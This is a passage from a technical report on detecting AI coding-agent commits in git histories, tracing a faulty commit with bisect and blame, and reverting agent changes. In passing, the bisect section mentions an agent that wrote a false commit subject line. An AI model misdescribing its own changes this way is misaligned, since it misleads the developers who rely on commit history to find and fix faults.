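Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to differences in workflow. Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and deliver their changes through pull requests, where squash merges erase the marks, while Claude Code usually commits directly. Codex's lack of a default trailer may also contribute.

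Khosravani and Mockus probably counted zero for Cursor because of how they searched, not because its agent leaves no marks. They looked for Cursor's name in square brackets after the author's name. On 20 October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the address that Cursor's agent uses and got about 40,700 matches among authors and co-authors.

The two sources also contain different kinds of work, even for the same tool. Devin appears in both, and new features make up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its classified commits. Fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Any statistic about how agent commits turn out, including the census's revert rates, therefore describes only the commits that its search method can find.

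### A project where agents made every commit

Measuring recall directly requires a repository where someone knows who made every commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a project that translated a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The researchers set goals, resolved disagreements with the published proof and checked the final theorem. Language-model sessions wrote all 126,367 lines of formal code and made all 2,778 commits.

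Lu and colleagues then counted how many of those commits showed an agent's involvement:

| What the commit shows | Commits |
|---|---|
| An agent's account as author | 464 |
| A person's account as author, with an agent trailer | 324 |
| A person's account as author, with no agent trailer | 1,990 |

Only 788 of the 2,778 agent commits (28.4%) had a mark identifying them as an agent's work. Searching by account alone would have found 16.7%. Treating unmarked commits as human would have wrongly credited the researchers with 1,990 commits.

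Early sessions ran in terminals on the researchers' own machines, used the git credentials already there and added no trailers, though nobody was trying to hide the agents. The researchers set up separate agent accounts and trailers only in later stages. The 28.4% is therefore an average over a changing setup, and recall was probably much lower for the early commits than for the late ones. The same pattern is likely in the history of any team that improved its marking partway through a project.

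The figure depends on the researchers' statement that agents made every commit, but they ran the sessions and were well placed to know. It can't be used to measure precision, because every mark must be correct in a repository with no human commits. It also comes from a single project with an unusual way of working. Still, it is not far from the 35% of agent-associated pull requests that had marks in Manji's count at Bashi AI.

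### Detecting agents by how they write

If marks are missing, software might still recognize agent commits from their content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. About five million predate coding agents and show how people's habits have changed. The rest date from June 2025 to August 2026 and include marked commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, but not Codex, because the study's labeling rules could not identify Codex's commits.

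The researchers labeled the agent commits by their marks and then removed the marks, along with tool names and links. They trained detectors to separate these commits from the unmarked ones, which they labeled "human", and tested each detector on repositories excluded from its training data.

A detector gives each commit a score. The usual measure of such scores, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector on the full test set, which weighed the words in the message and the code, reached an AUC of 0.859. However, flagging every commit above a chosen cutoff gave a precision of only 0.332 and a recall of 0.497.

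This is because agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test set. In a batch of 1,000 commits, that would be 59 by agents and 941 by people. A recall of 0.497 means that the detector flags 29 of the 59 agent commits. If those 29 are 33.2% of everything it flags, it flags 88 commits in total, and the other 59 are human commits flagged by mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
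| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Commits labeled human | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits, but there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, so most of the commits it flags are human. Dana would have to read 88 flagged commits to find 29 by agents, and she would still miss 30 other agent commits.

Some of the 59 apparent mistakes may be agent commits that never had a mark. The true precision could then be higher than 0.332, although Horikawa and colleagues don't know how far the labels distort their results, or in which direction.

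Precision also rises as agents make a larger share of the commits. If agents had made half of the 1,000 commits and the detector had kept the same error rates, it would have flagged 249 agent commits and 31 human ones, for a precision of 89%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents built a large proportion of its sampled projects almost entirely, even though much agent activity remains undetected. In such a project most flags would be correct, but Dana would learn little from them because she could already guess that most commits came from agents.

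The scores are more useful for deciding what to read first. Horikawa and colleagues used a detector that scores commits on 32 measurements, such as message length and the types of file changed. Among the highest-scoring 1% of commits, its precision was 0.316. At that rate, Dana would find about three agent commits by reading the top ten in the batch of 1,000, compared with an average of fewer than one in ten random commits. The other 56 agent commits would be further down the list.

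### What the detectors respond to

Most of the signal comes from the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. Removing all the message measurements lowered the AUC of the 32-measurement detector from 0.792 to 0.645. The word-based detector reached only 0.716 when given the code changes without the messages.

Much of the remaining signal comes from the size of the change. Horikawa and colleagues paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository and month whose message and code change were similar in size. The 32-measurement detector's AUC for Claude Code then fell to 0.543, barely better than guessing. Without this matching, the detector had mostly been picking out long messages on large changes.

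This makes detection weakest on commits that never had a mark, which are the ones Dana most needs it for. The test commits all had marks before the researchers removed them, so the agent had often written the message too. If Dana lets an agent edit the files and then types a five-word message herself, the commit has neither a mark nor the detector's main clue, an agent-written message. The detector might also mistake a colleague who writes careful, detailed messages for an agent. People now write longer messages than they did before AI assistants, which makes the difference between their messages and an agent's a less reliable clue.

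Stronger models don't solve the problem. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 with 16 labeled examples and no further training, about as good as the specially trained detectors. At the 5.9% agent share, its precision would have been 0.143, because it also flagged more human commits.

### New agents and later months

A team may start using a new agent before anyone has trained a detector to recognize it. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every repository where it appeared. The word-based detector's AUC fell to 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.630 for Copilot. The 32-measurement detector did better, at 0.702 and 0.706. But with a cutoff chosen on the other agents, it flagged only 0.5% of the Claude Code commits, so a team relying on it would greatly underestimate how much Claude Code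 was being used.

The same detector did better on Cursor, Devin and Jules, with AUCs of at least 0.893. The test included only 1,160, 75 and 313 commits from these agents, so the estimates are less certain. The detector may have done well because it had learned from Claude Code's long messages.

A detector's accuracy can also change over time even when the detector stays the same. One detector, which the researchers trained on commits from June 2025, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During the dip, fewer Copilot commits contained phrases from its standard workflow. For example, the share with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April. A manager using the detector to track Copilot's activity might have seen a decline when only the wording had changed.

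### Telling one agent from another

Ghaleb's AgenTag, published in August 2026, scores much higher, but mostly on a different task. It identifies which of five known agents produced a whole pull request. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only when both are.

| Agent | Pull requests | All signals, marks removed | Text only, marks removed | Text only, marks included |
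|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.899 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.556 | 0.446 | 0.717 |

Codex and Copilot are recognisable by their habits. Codex writes very short titles, descriptions and commit messages, and Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit titled "Initial plan", which a person can check for without any software. Removing the marks therefore makes little difference to recognising these two agents, but it lowers Claude Code's text-only score by 0.271.

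Claude Code is also the hardest agent to evaluate, because its pull requests can be identified in AIDev only by the trailer, which all 458 of them have. A detector that can read the trailer therefore partly reproduces the labeling rule. Ghaleb considers 0.446 the fair estimate of how well Claude Code's behavior alone identifies it. The lowest score thus belongs to an agent that works under people's own accounts, where a team has the least other evidence.

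Ghaleb's earlier study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), reports an F1 of 97.2% for the same five-way task. That task assumes that one of the five agents made the change, so the score is not the chance of catching an unmarked agent commit. AgenTag separates agents from people with an F1 of 0.89, measured on equal numbers of both. As in the half-and-half example above, precision would be lower wherever agents make a small share of the changes.

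AgenTag supports using detector scores to decide which pull requests to review first. Ghaleb removed all marks from the pull requests that AIDev labels as human, scored them, and then checked which had originally contained one. Of those that scored above 0.9, 39.1% had contained an explicit agent mark, compared with 5% overall. A high score was therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it didn't prove that an agent wrote the pull request. For agents that the detector wasn't trained on, Ghaleb likewise recommends using the scores to select pull requests for review rather than to decide who wrote them.

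### Estimating what a search has missed

After removing false matches, such as commits by a human colleague named Devin, a team should treat its count of marked commits as a minimum. If it keeps session logs, it can also estimate its recall, the share of agent commits that have marks. It could use the logs to list the commits that agents made in a recent week, then count how many are marked. If 20 out of 50 are, recall is 40%, and a month with 200 marked commits probably had around 500 agent commits. The estimate works only if the team used the same tools and settings in both periods and the logs cover everyone's sessions.

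That estimate gives the number of missing commits but doesn't identify them. A detector can suggest which unmarked commits to read first, but a low score doesn't rule a commit out, since about half of the agent commits in the 1,000-commit example fell below the cutoff. For maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote, Horikawa and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure, for instance through a trailer that an automated check looks for. Such a check can't guarantee a true answer, but unlike a detector run a year later, it prompts Dana to answer while she still knows whether an agent wrote the commit.

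## Finding the change that broke a deployment

A search for commit trailers may miss more than half of a repository's agent commits. After a bad deployment, this usually doesn't matter, because the team doesn't have to search by who made the change.

In an invented example, Dana's team deploys release v42, and some customers receive invoices with wrong totals. The previous release, v41, did not have this problem. The team squash-merges, so the 200 commits added to main between the two releases form a single line. Agents made 80 of those commits, and about 27 of the 80 are marked as agent-made.

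### From the failing release to a list of suspects

The team first rolls production back to v41's build, which removes the effect of all 200 commits at once, whoever wrote them. The web company Automattic followed a similar order in 2024. According to Newman's *Red Tide Revert*, its engineers investigated an alert, asked whether a recent production change could have caused it and, if so, removed that change.

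With customers out of danger, Dana needs the hashes of two commits: the one that v42's build came from and the last good one. A deployment record gives both. The previous release isn't always a good one, because customers may have taken weeks to notice the fault, so she should test v41 before relying on it. She can then list the commits in between:

```
git log --oneline v41..v42
```

Git lists every commit it can reach from v42 by following parent links, except those it can also reach from v41. This selection doesn't use dates, so a backdated commit like IronWorm's would still appear. The `--since` option filters by date and could miss it.

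Dana can shorten the list by time and by file, or follow the history of particular lines:

```
git log --oneline v41..v42 --since="2026-11-02" -- src/billing
git log v41..v42 -L 40,60:src/invoice.ts
```

Both commands depend on a guess about where the fault is. If billing totals are wrong and 12 commits touched the billing code, reading those commits first is sensible, but the error could also come from someone changing a currency table in another folder.

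To list the agents' commits, she has to search the author, the committer and the message:

```
git log --oneline v41..v42 -i --author=copilot --author="cursor agent"
git log --oneline v41..v42 -i --committer=claude
git log --oneline v41..v42 -i -E \
  --grep='^(co-authored-by|assisted-by|generated-by|made-with|ai-tool):.*(claude|codex|copilot|cursor)'
```

Tools put their names in different fields, so Dana needs to run all three searches separately. According to Git's manual for `git log`, extra options generally narrow the results, so a combined search could return nothing. If the team uses Git AI, adding `--notes=ai` makes `--grep` search the notes as well.

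In the example, these searches return about 27 commits and miss about 53. If every commit is equally likely to be the faulty one, the chance that it is among the 27 is 13.5%. Even if agent commits were twice as likely as others to break something, the chance would be 19%. Dana would probably not find the faulty commit even by reading all 27 carefully.

### Blame and its gaps

If Dana knows which lines compute the total, `git blame` may be quicker:

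```
git blame -L 40,60 v41..v42 -- src/invoice.ts
```

In the output, lines unchanged since v41 show v41's hash, so recent changes are easy to spot. The last change to a line may only have re-indented it, and the `-w` option ignores such whitespace changes.

`git blame` shows nothing about deleted lines, as its manual warns. If the faulty commit removed the call that rounded each total, there is no line to look up. Dana could instead run `git log -S'roundToCents' v41..v42`, which finds commits that added or removed that text. A change to one file may also cause a fault that appears in another. *AgentSZZ* (2026), which describes an agent that traces bugs to commits, reports that fixed tracing methods often fail in such cases and that its agent raised recall on them by up to 300%.

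### Bisect

Bisect needs no guess about the file. Dana supplies a good commit, a bad commit and a test that can tell them apart. Git checks out the commit in the middle, and the result shows which half contains the fault. If the faulty commit is number 137 of the 200, the search could run like this:

| Test | Commit tested | Result | Commits still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Good | 101 to 200 |
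| 2 | 150 | Bad | 101 to 150 |
| 3 | 125 | Good | 126 to 150 |
| 4 | 137 | Bad | 126 to 137 |
| 5 | 131 | Good | 132 to 137 |
| 6 | 134 | Good | 135 to 137 |
| 7 | 135 | Good | 136 and 137 |
| 8 | 136 | Good | 137 |

Bisect needs at most log₂ *n* tests, rounded up, to search *n* suspect commits in a linear history, regardless of the authors named on them. Seven tests can separate 128 commits and eight can separate 256, so 200 commits need at most eight.

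A script can run the whole search:

```
git bisect start v42 v41
git bisect run ~/check-totals.sh
git bisect reset
```

The script builds the program, creates a sample invoice and ends with an exit code, a number that indicates the result. According to Git's manual for bisect, 0 means good, 125 means that the script couldn't test this version, and any other number up to 127 means bad. The manual advises keeping the script outside the repository because Git replaces the repository's files at every step.

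A history with branches has no obvious middle commit to test. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) explains how git chooses one. For each of the *N* suspect commits, git counts the suspects in that commit's history, including the commit itself. If this count is *X*, a good result clears *X* suspects and a bad one clears *N* − *X*, so git tests the commit for which the smaller of these two numbers is largest.

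Recent commits are more likely than old ones to have caused a newly reported bug, but ordinary bisection treats them all as equally likely. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,172 bug reports from the compiler GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB. On average across the three projects, half of the faulty commits were in the most recent 0.69% of the history when someone reported the bug. Weighting the search by how far back earlier faults had been reduced the number of steps by about 26% compared with ordinary bisection. In a history as long as GCC's, 0.69% is still about 1,500 commits. A team that knows its last good release already gets much of this advantage by searching only the commits made since then.

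Language models can also suggest a suspect by reading commits instead of running them. Automattic gave a model 28 pairs of a commit and a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program fails. In its best run, the model judged correctly in 26 cases whether the commit had caused the failure. *LLMBisect* (2025) reports 91% accuracy at finding the faulty commit, using commit messages as well as code. A misleading message could cause such a tool to pick the wrong commit. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) found that Claude Code often looked at subject lines when it searched for faulty commits, and Cockayne's agent had written a false one. Dana can check any suggestion by testing the suspect, which should fail, and its parent, which should pass.

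### What defeats bisect

Bisect relies on three assumptions: one commit introduced the fault, every later version has it, and the test result is always correct. *Time Travel* (2025), which adds a language model to bisect, observes that these assumptions often fail in large repositories.

An unreliable test does the most damage, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining commits. If Dana's test is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all eight answers are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to about 94% if the errors are independent. If she later spots a wrong answer, she can save the steps with `git bisect log`, delete the mistake and continue with `git bisect replay`.

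A correct bisect result is less useful when the commit is large. If commit 137 is a squash merge that changed 40 files, Dana knows which pull request broke the totals but still has to find the fault in it. Couder therefore recommends one small logical change per commit. If the forge still has the pull request's original commits, Dana can fetch and bisect them.

Those original commits may not all build, especially if an agent committed half-finished work. Git can skip a version that doesn't build. Couder notes that such versions tend to be adjacent, because a broken build stays broken until someone repairs it. If the faulty commit is among the skipped ones, git can only list the candidates. Squash merges keep these broken steps off main but produce larger commits. Ordinary merge commits preserve the smaller commits, and the `--first-parent` option avoids the broken steps by testing only the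 state of main after each merge. This identifies the pull request, and a second bisect can then search its individual commits.

Two changes that pass their tests separately can also fail together. For example, one branch might change a function to return cents instead of dollars while another adds a call that expects dollars. Bisecting main will point to whichever change was merged second, although its author did nothing wrong at the time. If a person wrote one change and an agent wrote the other, the merge order determines which of them appears to have caused the failure. Dana should therefore treat the commit bisect finds as the point where the symptom began, and read the code it interacts with before reverting it.

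A failure may also come from outside the code, such as an expired certificate, a changed server setting or damaged data. On Dana's laptop, every version might then pass the test, or every version might fail. If she has marked v42 as bad only because it failed in production, bisect will still report a commit as the cause, with no warning that the fault isn't in the history. Running the script on v41 and v42 before bisecting would reveal the problem.

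### What volume changes

Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure seems to describe its busiest day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. *Git with the times* (Dolezal, 2026) cites GitHub's figures, which show that commits there also rose, from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion a month by August.

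The number of tests bisect needs rises slowly with this growth, from at most 12 for a day with 2,500 merges to at most 15 for a day with 30,000. A list of marked commits grows in proportion to the total. With the same shares as in Dana's example, 30,000 merges would include 12,000 by agents, of which 4,000 would be marked. Nobody can read 4,000 commits during an outage, and the other 8,000 agent merges would be missing from the list.

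The time per test becomes more of a problem. If each build and test takes 20 minutes, 15 tests take five hours, and at the peak rate more than 6,000 changes would arrive in the meantime. `git bisect` tests one commit at a time, but a team could write a tool that uses 15 machines to test 15 evenly spaced commits at once. Each round would cut the number of suspect commits to a sixteenth, so four rounds, or 80 minutes, would be enough to search 30,000 commits.

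More merges also mean more simultaneous faults. If one merge in 1,000 broke something, a day with 30,000 merges would contain about 30 faults. A script that only checks whether the program works might then find a different fault from the one customers reported, so the test has to check for the reported symptom. Frequent deployments also help by leaving fewer merges to search. With fifty evenly spaced deployments a day, each would contain 600 merges, and ten tests would be enough to bisect them. For a batch that fails its tests, *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) reports that ranking commits by how likely they are to have caused the fault can take fewer test runs than bisection.

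At this scale, the same method may require different commands. According to *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026), Anthropic replaced git for its main repository with Scion, a system that runs blame and history searches on the server.

### The argument that recovery needs attribution

Pan, in *The Invisible Author Problem*, describes how engineers use blame when something breaks. It takes them from a line to a commit, then to a pull request and an author who remembers why the code is as it is. If an agent wrote the code, they may reach only a developer who accepted it without fully understanding it. One could conclude that a team can't recover from an agent's mistake unless it knows which changes the agent made. That conclusion needs three premises:

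1. The fault lies in a commit.
2. Knowing that an agent made the commit narrows the search.
3. The marks on agent commits are complete and true.

A commit is often at fault, and rolling back to v41 helps check this. If the totals stay wrong under v41, Dana should look at settings and data first. This check can mislead her if v42 altered stored data when it started, because v41 would then calculate wrong totals from that data even though a commit was to blame. Marks on commits wouldn't help if an agent had caused the failure by changing a shared database rather than code.

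Knowing that an agent made the faulty change shortens the search only slightly. Suppose all 80 agent commits were marked and Dana somehow knew that one of them was faulty. She could bisect those 80 alone, which would take up to seven tests instead of eight.

However, she doesn't know this at the start, and if she assumed it wrongly, she would blame the wrong commit. If a person had caused the fault, a search limited to agent commits would end at the first agent commit after it. Testing that commit's parent would expose the error, because the parent would fail too. Attribution saves more work when no test can reproduce the fault and someone has to read the commits, because they can read 80 instead of 200, provided an agent caused the fault.

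The premise about marks is the weakest. In the example, 53 agent commits have no marks, and the assumed share of one third is close to the 28% that Lu and colleagues measured and the 35% that Manji measured. An empty trailer search therefore doesn't rule out an agent's commit as the cause. Some marks are also false, such as the Copilot credits that Visual Studio Code added by mistake.

Rollback and bisect work without any of this information, so the argument fails for ordinary recovery. Pan's own, narrower point is more convincing. After bisect finds the commit, someone still has to decide what the faulty code was meant to do, and the author or the session log can help.

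### Looking for related faults

Attribution matters more in a second search, for other commits with the same mistake. Suppose commit 137 rounds each invoice line down instead of to the nearest cent. The commit isn't marked as an agent's work, but the colleague named as its author remembers that Claude Code wrote it, and the session log shows four other commits from the same afternoon. Those four may share the mistake. Bisect wouldn't have found them, because it stops at the first commit that fails a particular test, and any other faults may not have caused visible trouble yet.

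Commits from the same session are the obvious place to start, because the agent worked on them with the same instructions and misunderstandings. To find them, Dana needs a session identifier, such as the log address in Copilot's trailer or the session ID in a Git AI note. A trailer that gives only the model's name isn't enough, because many sessions can share it. If commit 137 lost its trailer because of a tool's settings, the session's other commits probably lack one too.

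The mistake may instead come from a standing instruction. If the repository's `CLAUDE.md` file contains a rule to round amounts down, `git log -p -- CLAUDE.md` shows when someone added it. Every agent commit since then may contain the same mistake, including those from other people's sessions. The 53 unmarked commits do the most harm in this case because Dana has no list of them. Rolling back to v41 also wouldn't remove the mistake from older releases.

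The evidence for searching commits by the model that wrote them is mixed. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model it studied repeated its own pattern of security weaknesses across unrelated kinds of application. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same feature came with the same flaw 51% of the time, by the study's measure. This suggests that a flaw in one commit is a reason to check the model's other commits.

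*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts and found the same kinds of vulnerability in code from all three. For example, every email program it examined let an attacker insert content into the message template. The two results are compatible because models can share common mistakes but differ in how often they make others. But if the task or prompt leads to the flaw, a search limited to one model's name would miss the same flaw in another model's commits. Both studies examined programs that models wrote from prompts, not commits to an established codebase, so they are indirect evidence for Dana's case.

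She can also search for the faulty code itself, which requires no attribution. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) found that an agent could reduce a fix to short pieces of text and search for them, and suggests using such patterns to find similar bugs elsewhere. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes BugStone, a tool that takes a bug with a known fix and searches the rest of the program for the same pattern. Its test data contain 80 recurring patterns and 850 fixes, an average of more than ten fixes per pattern.

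Dana could start with `git grep -n 'Math.floor'`, which searches code of any age and would also find the line if a colleague had copied it by hand. It would miss a fault that has the same cause but is written differently. A rule to round amounts down could produce `Math.floor` in one file and `TRUNC` in a database query, and Dana would need the session log or the date of the rule to connect them.

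## Undoing agent changes once they are found

Dana's team has rolled production back to v41 and traced the wrong totals to commit 137, which rounds each invoice line down instead of to the nearest cent. The main branch still contains that commit, so the next deployment from it would bring the fault back. Someone has to undo the change in the source code before then. Git has several commands for this, and their names are confusingly similar.

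### Rollback, revert and reset

A rollback redeploys the previous working build and leaves the repository unchanged. It is useful at the start of an outage because the team can do it before anyone knows which commit is at fault. It also removes from production every good change made since that build, and the team can't release anything new until main is safe to deploy, so a rollback is usually a stopgap.

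A revert is a new commit that undoes the changes of an earlier one. Both commits stay in the history, along with all the commits in between, so reverting is suitable for any commit that colleagues already have, including commit 137.

The command `git reset` moves a branch back to an earlier commit, removing every later commit from the branch. An early version of Git's reset manual recommends it for redoing a recent commit without showing the undo in the history. That fits an agent's commits that Dana hasn't pushed yet. Tower, which makes a desktop Git program, similarly recommends resetting a merge that exists only on your machine and reverting one that you have pushed.

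Resetting main to commit 136 would discard the faulty commit 137 and the 63 commits after it, and Dana would have to force-push the shorter history to the forge. A colleague whose copy still contained commit 137 could then bring it back with the next merge. The reset would also remove the agent's commit, with any trailer, from the history that the team searches after the next failure.

`git restore` can replace a single file with an earlier version without moving the branch. Restoring `src/invoice.ts` from commit 136 would fix the rounding but lose every later change to that file. Git's manual warns that `git restore` and `git reset --hard` discard uncommitted work.

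### How git works out a revert

Git reverts a commit by comparing three versions of each file. Asthana (2026), in *replay*, a patch that adds another way to revert commits, describes the operation as a three-way merge. The faulty commit serves as the common ancestor, the current code is one side, and the faulty commit's parent is the other. For each part of a file, there are three main outcomes:

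1. If the current code still matches the faulty commit, git puts the parent's version back.
2. If the faulty commit didn't change that part, git keeps the current code.
3. If the faulty commit changed it and someone has since changed it to something else, git reports a conflict, and a person has to decide.

Suppose commit 137 replaced `Math.round(amount * 100)` with `Math.floor(amount * 100)`. If nobody has touched the line since, git restores `Math.round` and the revert is finished. But in commit 180 Dana's colleague Sam added currency conversion to the same line. Git then stops and writes both versions into the file:

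```
<<<<<<< HEAD
const cents = Math.floor(amount * rate * 100);
=======
const cents = Math.round(amount * 100);
>>>>>>> parent of 4c8e2d1 (Round invoice lines)
```

The upper line is the current code and the lower one comes from commit 136. The correct line, `Math.round(amount * rate * 100)`, is in neither version, so Dana has to write it. If she kept the lower line to remove the agent's change, she would fix the rounding but delete Sam's currency conversion.

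A revert without conflicts can still break the program, because git compares text and doesn't check what the code does. If commit 137 also added a function that another file started calling in commit 170, reverting 137 would delete the function and leave the call. After a revert, Dana should therefore build the program and run all its tests, as well as the script she used for bisect.

Git starts a revert commit's message with "Revert" and includes the hash of the original commit. The manual strongly recommends adding the reason. The author is whoever made the revert, so `git blame` will show that person's name on restored lines, even if a colleague wrote them years ago. Git's standard message doesn't copy the original trailers, so the hash remains as the link back to the agent's commit.

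### Reverting a merge commit

A merge commit has two parents, and git can't determine which one represents the main line of work. Whoever reverts the merge has to specify it with `-m`, usually as `git revert -m 1 <hash>`. Merging the repaired branch later is harder.

In the history below, an agent made commits A and B, and M merged them into main. The merge broke something, so Dana reverted it with W. The agent then added two fixes, C and D, to the same branch:

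```
main     P---o---M---x---W---x
          \     /
branch     A---B-------C---D
```

If Dana merges the branch again, main gets C and D but not A and B. *How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008) explains that a revert undoes a merge's changes to the files but leaves the merge in the history. M still records that the branch joined main at B, so git uses B as the common ancestor for the next merge. Since B, main has removed the agent's code and the branch hasn't changed it, so git keeps it removed.

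The remedy is to revert the revert with `git revert W` and then merge the branch. This applies only if the agent added its fixes on top of the old commits. If the agent rebuilt the whole branch from the current main, Dana can merge it directly, and reverting W first would create many needless conflicts.

The mistake is easy to make with an agent, because telling it to fix the branch will probably produce commits like C and D. The merge may succeed without a conflict, and the new pull request would list only the fixes, which look complete on their own. Yorav-Raphael (2024), in *Regarding howto/revert-a-faulty-merge.txt*, points out that the usual remedy depends on someone remembering it before the next merge. He suggests making the revert on the source branch and merging that into main instead.

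Torvalds advises against reverting a merge if there is an alternative. The revert is one commit that undoes everything the branch brought in, so a later bisect that ends at the revert can't show which of the undone changes matters. He recommends finding the faulty commit inside the branch and reverting or fixing only that.

### Reverting a squash merge

A squash merge is easier to reverse because it produces an ordinary commit with one parent, so `git revert` needs no `-m`. Git also doesn't record the old branch as merged. After the revert, the agent can therefore add fixes to that branch and merge all of its work into main, provided that nobody merged main into the branch while main contained the squashed commit.

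The disadvantage is that the revert covers the whole pull request. If commit 137 is a squash merge that changed 40 files, git undoes the changes to all 40 because of one bad line. Dana can keep part of it by preparing the revert without committing, and then putting back the files that she wants to keep:

```
git revert -n 4c8e2d1
git restore --source=HEAD --staged --worktree src/export.ts
git commit
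```

Her message should mention that the revert is partial, or colleagues will assume the whole pull request was reverted. Since she already knows which line is wrong, she could even more simply change `Math.floor` back to `Math.round` by hand. Reverting the whole pull request makes more sense when nobody yet understands the fault.

### Reverting everything an agent did

Suppose the rounding error came from a rule in `CLAUDE.md`, and Dana's manager asks her to remove all the agents' work since v41. She can identify about 27 of the 80 agent commits from their marks. Even if she could identify all 80, reverting them would be much harder than reverting one.

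The order of reverts matters because later commits can build on earlier ones. If an agent, rather than Sam, had added the currency conversion in commit 180, reverting commit 137 first would cause the same conflict as before. Reverting commit 180 first would return the line to the state that commit 137 left it in, and commit 137 would then revert cleanly. For this reason, git reverts a range of commits from newest to oldest. The agents' commits are scattered among other people's, so Dana has to list them one by one, newest first. With the `-n` option, she can apply all the reverts, test the result and make a single commit.

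Reverting a whole pull request in one step can avoid some conflicts, according to Git's manual for the experimental command `git replay`. If an agent added a debugging line in one commit and deleted it in the next, reverting the commits separately would first put the line back, which could conflict with a colleague's later edit in the same place. A one-step revert avoids this because it compares only the code before and after the pull request, and neither version contains the line.

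Other people's later work may also depend on the agent's. If an agent renames a function and colleagues adapt their code to the new name, undoing the rename breaks that code. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched 60,324 file changes from Python projects for renames and other changes that could break other code. They found them in 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of people's. But agents had the higher rate when restructuring code (6.72%, against 4.36% for people) and doing routine upkeep (9.35%, against 4.95%). An agent's new feature is therefore probably easier to remove than its clean-up of old code. The figures include some functions that nothing else uses, so they overstate the practical breakage.

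People also edit the files that agents create. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier study of 508 such files in which people made 83.2% of the commits, though some of those commits may have been unmarked agent work. If Dana reverts the commit that created a file and Sam has edited it since, git will report a conflict between deleting the file, which would discard Sam's edits, and keeping Sam's version.

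Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, provide indirect evidence of how quickly old changes become hard to undo. They built test problems for coding agents by undoing merged pull requests, written by anyone, in the current version of three Kotlin projects. Git could apply the old change in reverse, with no further help, for only 146 of the 350 problems they kept:

| Project | Problems kept | Reversed cleanly |
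|---|---|---|
| Koog | 119 | 25 (21%) |
| Kotest | 100 | 56 (56%) |
| Ktor | 131 | 65 (50%) |

They used `git apply --reverse`, which is stricter than `git revert` because it doesn't do a three-way merge by default, so Dana might do better. On the other hand, the table leaves out many pull requests that were too hard to reverse or whose reversal broke no test. In a fourth project, Tracy, all 213 production files changed over three months because someone had renamed a package. Only 5 of Tracy's 203 pull requests produced a usable problem.

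A mass revert removes good changes even when it works perfectly. If commit 137 is the only faulty one, reverting all 80 also removes 79 that work, perhaps including a security fix. Dana could instead start from v41 and copy over the 120 human commits with `git cherry-pick`. Asthana notes that a cherry-pick is the same three-way merge as a revert, with the commit and its parent swapped, so human commits that build on agent code would cause conflicts there too. Reverting the commits that share the mistake and reviewing the rest makes more sense.

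### When a model writes the revert

A team facing dozens of conflicts may ask an agent to undo the changes. Kozyrev and colleagues tried something similar with a language model. When git couldn't reverse a change to a file, and the file was small enough, they gave the model the current file and the original change and asked it to reconstruct the earlier code.

A later automated check on an intermediate set of 280 problems from Koog rejected 56 of them. In 36 cases, the reversal had removed an import that the remaining code needed, so the project didn't compile. In 26, it had deleted the only call to a function but left the function. Six problems had both defects.

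Thirty-six of the 56 had already passed a check based on the project's tests. That check accepted a reversal if it made a test fail, but a missing import also makes tests fail. Dana would want the tests to pass after a revert, so her first build would expose the missing import. The leftover function could easily pass her tests and stay in the code, where a colleague or another agent might start using it again.

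The automated check looked for only these two defects, so it may have missed others. The 280 problems may also include some that git reversed without the model, in which case the model's own error rate would be higher than 20%. The result comes from a single project and a task in which people didn't review each reversal, so it doesn't give a general failure rate for agents.

It does suggest letting git revert whatever it can and using an agent only for the conflicts. Dana can then compare each file with the version in commit 136. Any difference should come from a later commit she meant to keep.

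### What a revert leaves changed

A revert changes only files in the repository, so it does not undo anything else the agent's commands changed. The session log is the best place to look for those other changes.

| Effect | What remains after a revert | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Database migration | The new table structure and any converted data | A reverse migration, or a backup if the migration deleted data |
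| Deleted data | The missing records | A backup from before the deletion |
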